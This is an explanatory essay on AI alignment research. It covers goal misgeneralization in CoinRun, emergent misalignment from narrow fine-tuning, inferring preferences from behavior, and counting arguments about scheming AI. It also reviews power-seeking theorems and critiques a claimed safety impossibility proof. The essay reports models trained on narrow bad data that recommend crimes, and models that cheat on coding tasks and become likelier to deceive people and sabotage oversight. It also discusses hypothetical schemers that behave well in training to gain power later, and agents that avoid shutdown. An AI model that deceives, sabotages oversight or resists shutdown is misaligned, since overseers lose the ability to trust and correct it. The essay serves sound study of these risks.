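Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained an agent that started at the left of each level and earned a reward for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

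In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward, so no number of extra levels of the same kind could have distinguished them. The agent's inductive bias determined which goal it learned. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new situation but pursued the wrong goal. They think it could be more dangerous than a loss of skill, since an agent that has lost its skills can cause harm only by accident.

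*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, after training on 100,000 levels, got randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

It can be hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favored color over shape.

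Better data can help. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere, although its training was still compatible with the goal "get coins that are on the right". The inductive bias helped in this case, so an agent can learn the intended goal even when the data don't determine it. But developers have to notice an ambiguity before they can add data to resolve it, and ambiguities are harder to notice in an instruction to be helpful than in a task about collecting a coin.

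### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a more surprising kind of generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training the finished model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterward, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

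The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of responses to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

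Training on material other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model misbehave broadly. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

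One explanation is that the model already contains something like a villainous character, which narrow training strengthens. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that had grown stronger after the training, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single patterns in open models. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

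Nadaf tested whether the pattern is necessary by blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the chosen directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, and all the results come from one model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's character changes. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The less similar a question was, the less malicious the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This pattern did not appear when models were directly prompted to play an evil character. Presenting the same content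 as code instead of advice or conversation also cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

The size of the effect therefore depends on details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely a side effect of differences in response length. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, so it is worth checking whether such fixes last.

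Nobody has found an easy way to stop harmful training in one area from affecting a model's behavior in others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule for a model trained on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well but was much better aligned on other questions.

These results matter for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by confining it to a domain. If a company fine-tunes a general language model to give car advice, the model can still talk about money, medicine and politics, and a fault in the car data may affect its answers on all of them. A system trained only on protein data has no such abilities to corrupt. Developers therefore have to limit what a system can do, because giving it a narrow job isn't enough to confine it.

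The experiments are weaker evidence about takeover, because most of them test how models answer questions, and a model that recommends a bank robbery isn't necessarily planning one. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, though they didn't become broadly misaligned.

### Can behavior reveal what someone wants?

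Developers could avoid specifying a goal by having an AI work out what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a no-free-lunch theorem about this approach. They describe a person with two parts:

- A **reward function**, R, which gives a value to each action in each situation.
- A **planner**, p, which turns those values into behavior. It includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

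Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose a man eats cake every evening, although there is salad in the fridge. At least four explanations fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | He takes what he wants most | More cake |
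| Anything but cake | He takes what he wants least | Salad |
| Nothing at all | He takes cake out of pure reflex | Nothing |
| To be healthy | He plans well but gives in to temptation | Keeping cake out of the house |

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior. More observation doesn't help identify the reward function, since the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

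A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, although it does overcome the usual no-free-lunch theorems. Any complete explanation has to generate the person's behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior. The first three explanations in the table are about that simple, because each needs only a description of the behavior and a few extra lines of code. The fourth also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. Reversing both parts of any explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and chooses the worst option, also produces an explanation that is about equally simple.

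Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, because an account of human bias needs a lot of detail and people disagree widely about what is rational. Explanations that are "about equally simple" can also differ slightly in complexity, and under the weights in Solomonoff induction, a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. The theorem therefore shows that a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to exclude an absurd explanation, not that a learner with that preference will always choose one.

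People still manage to judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and that developers will have to build similar assumptions into AI. Even a language model that has read an enormous amount about what people want needs such assumptions, because speech is also behavior, and it is evidence of people's wishes only if we assume they mostly mean what they say. Developers can reasonably make that assumption.

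This theorem reveals a difference between learning facts and learning goals. A system that misunderstands how a lock works will fail to open it and can learn from the failure. But if it misunderstands what its owner wants, it may succeed at everything it attempts and receive no correction unless the owner objects. Greater intelligence would help it predict the owner's behavior, but even perfect predictions wouldn't reveal what the owner wants without some assumption about how people's behavior relates to their wishes.

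### Do bad goals outnumber good ones?

None of this shows how likely an AI is to have a bad goal. Some writers try to estimate that by counting possible systems. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming describes one such argument, about "schemers", which are AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that sincerely does what its trainers reward needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals would give it a reason to behave well for now. On this argument, more of the possible systems that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

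Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are therefore more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by the same reasoning, training should almost always produce networks that fail on new cases.

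They illustrate this with a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. Networks trained this way generalize, although the expected accuracy on the remaining problems would be 1 in 19,999 if every function that fits those 992 were equally likely. Networks can also fail to generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced image classifiers that did almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new cases. Many had settings close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new cases.

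The parody shows that a large number of bad possibilities doesn't make a bad outcome likely. Counting also gives different answers depending on what one counts, as *counting arguments in ai safety* explains using Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the line's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random. Similarly, counting possible goals may give a different answer from counting possible network settings.

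Carlsmith replied that he puts more trust in a looser argument. Since there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He compared this to guessing where a man went for dinner. If most nearby restaurants are Chinese, it is reasonable to take seriously that he went to a Chinese one, even though he didn't choose at random. Belrose and Pope objected that the looser argument would also have predicted that networks fail on new cases. Another reader answered that this objection relies on hindsight, because researchers worked hard to find methods that generalize and haven't yet worked as hard to find methods that prevent scheming.

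Another reply is to count programs instead, giving shorter ones exponentially more weight. One side favored this in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The other side pointed out that it is "definitely not an indifference principle", since it assumes a good deal about what is likely. This weighting avoids the parody because it favors networks that generalize, but anyone who uses it has to show that scheming takes a shorter program than honest behavior.

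### Most goals reward keeping options open

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more precise result, that in many simplified worlds most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door to a hall with three rooms. Each of the four rooms has a different reward. There are 24 ways to arrange the rewards among the rooms, and in 18 of them the best room is on the right. If the left room stands for being switched off, then the agent can get the highest reward by staying on in three-quarters of the arrangements.

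The proof takes a reward function, rearranges its rewards among the possible outcomes, and counts how many of the rearrangements favor keeping options open. It doesn't assume that all reward functions are equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorem for search relies on the same symmetry, since search methods perform equally well on average when all rearrangements of a problem are equally likely.

Developers don't choose rewards at random from all the rearrangements, which for a cleaning robot include rewards for dirty floors and broken vases. The theorem also describes agents that plan perfectly, not the ones training produces, and Turner himself later criticized counting arguments about deceptive AI. But the idea that power is useful for many goals doesn't depend on counting goals. Byrnes's solar-cell AI had a goal that somebody might choose, and it still had a reason to acquire money and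 computers. An example like this is more convincing than the share of all conceivable goals, but it doesn't show how often training produces agents that reason this way.

### Can one reject equal weights in only one place?

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges rejects the no-free-lunch argument against optimization and the counting argument for AI doom for the same reason. The first treats problems, and the second AI systems, as random draws from a huge space, but the problems people work on and the systems they build are related to what already exists. Gyges also thinks this mistake is the core of MIRI's case for near-certain catastrophe.

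The comparison with the no-free-lunch theorems holds exactly for the strict counting argument. If training picked at random among all functions that fit the data, the resulting system would be useless on new cases, so it couldn't scheme. Someone who predicts a competent schemer must therefore claim that training strongly favors competence but leaves the goal to something like chance. Carlsmith discusses a picture of AI that would make this possible, in which a general "goal-achieving engine" has a separate slot for the goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot.

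Belrose and Pope also have a consistency problem, however. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that keeping the engine separate from the goal is inefficient and says this follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. But that theorem relies on the kind of equal weighting that Belrose and Pope reject. Their argument would be better if it relied only on their observation that networks trained as a whole for a task usually outperform ones assembled from reusable parts.

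Rejecting equal weights in both places doesn't show that AI will have good goals. Neural networks succeed on cases they haven't seen, which is direct evidence that their bias suits prediction. The corresponding evidence about goals, that trained systems pursue the intended goal in situations unlike their training, is mixed. The CoinRun agent learned an easier goal than the one its trainers intended. Gyges is right that today's AI learns from human data, which makes its goals far from random, but Vetter and colleagues traced misaligned behavior to stories that humans wrote.

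A person can therefore be more confident that AI will become capable than that it will be aligned, without assuming that all possibilities are equally likely in either case, because the world corrects a system's false predictions but not a goal that differs from its developers' intentions. This difference supports serious concern, but not the near-certainty of catastrophe that counting possible goals seems to justify. Nor does it support dismissing such counts while still using the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that dangerous general agents can't exist.

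### The "Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and claims to prove that AI systems can't be both safe and highly capable. The argument starts from a supposed paradox. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, but to teach a system to be safe, they would need examples that cover every rule in every context. The addition network is a counterexample to the general argument, since it learned from about one problem in 100,000. Yao's argument has more force against a demand for perfect safety, because a system that generalizes well can still fail.

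One of the proofs is a counting argument. If only one of all the possible functions is safe, then safe functions are a vanishingly small share of the total. But a function can be rare in this sense and still be easy to implement. Pocket calculators, for example, compute the only function that gives the right answer to every addition problem.

Another proof is meant to show that the safe settings of a network take up no volume in the space of possible settings. But Yao assumes that a network's margin of safety changes continuously with its settings. A network with some margin therefore stays safe under every small enough change, so the safe settings around it do have volume. A related proof, that training will never reach the safe settings, assumes without proof that they form an extremely thin set. Yao's own simulation suggests otherwise. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) met its safety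 standard, whereas the expected number would be zero if the safe set had no volume.

Yao also tries to extend the results from perfect safety to a small tolerated error rate. That proof relies on the claim that every policy that meets a loose standard also meets a stricter one, but only the reverse is true.

Yao's strongest result is about checking policies. For a policy that takes m bits of input, verifying that the error rate is below a tolerance smaller than 2⁻ᵐ is intractable in the worst case. Yao proves this by turning a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is always true. A fast way to check every policy would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any formula is always true, which is a famously hard problem. As with the earlier limits on certification, a particular trained network may still be easy to check.

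The proof also doesn't cover the standard that Yao thinks society will demand, at most one failure in a billion. One in a billion is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ only if m is 29 or less. A policy with 29 bits of input has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer testing 1,000 a second could try them all in about six days. For policies with many more bits of input, the proof applies only to much stricter standards.

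Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable, misaligned system would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason not to rely on average performance, but it can't show that every capable system will be misaligned, because it applies only to systems that are already misaligned.
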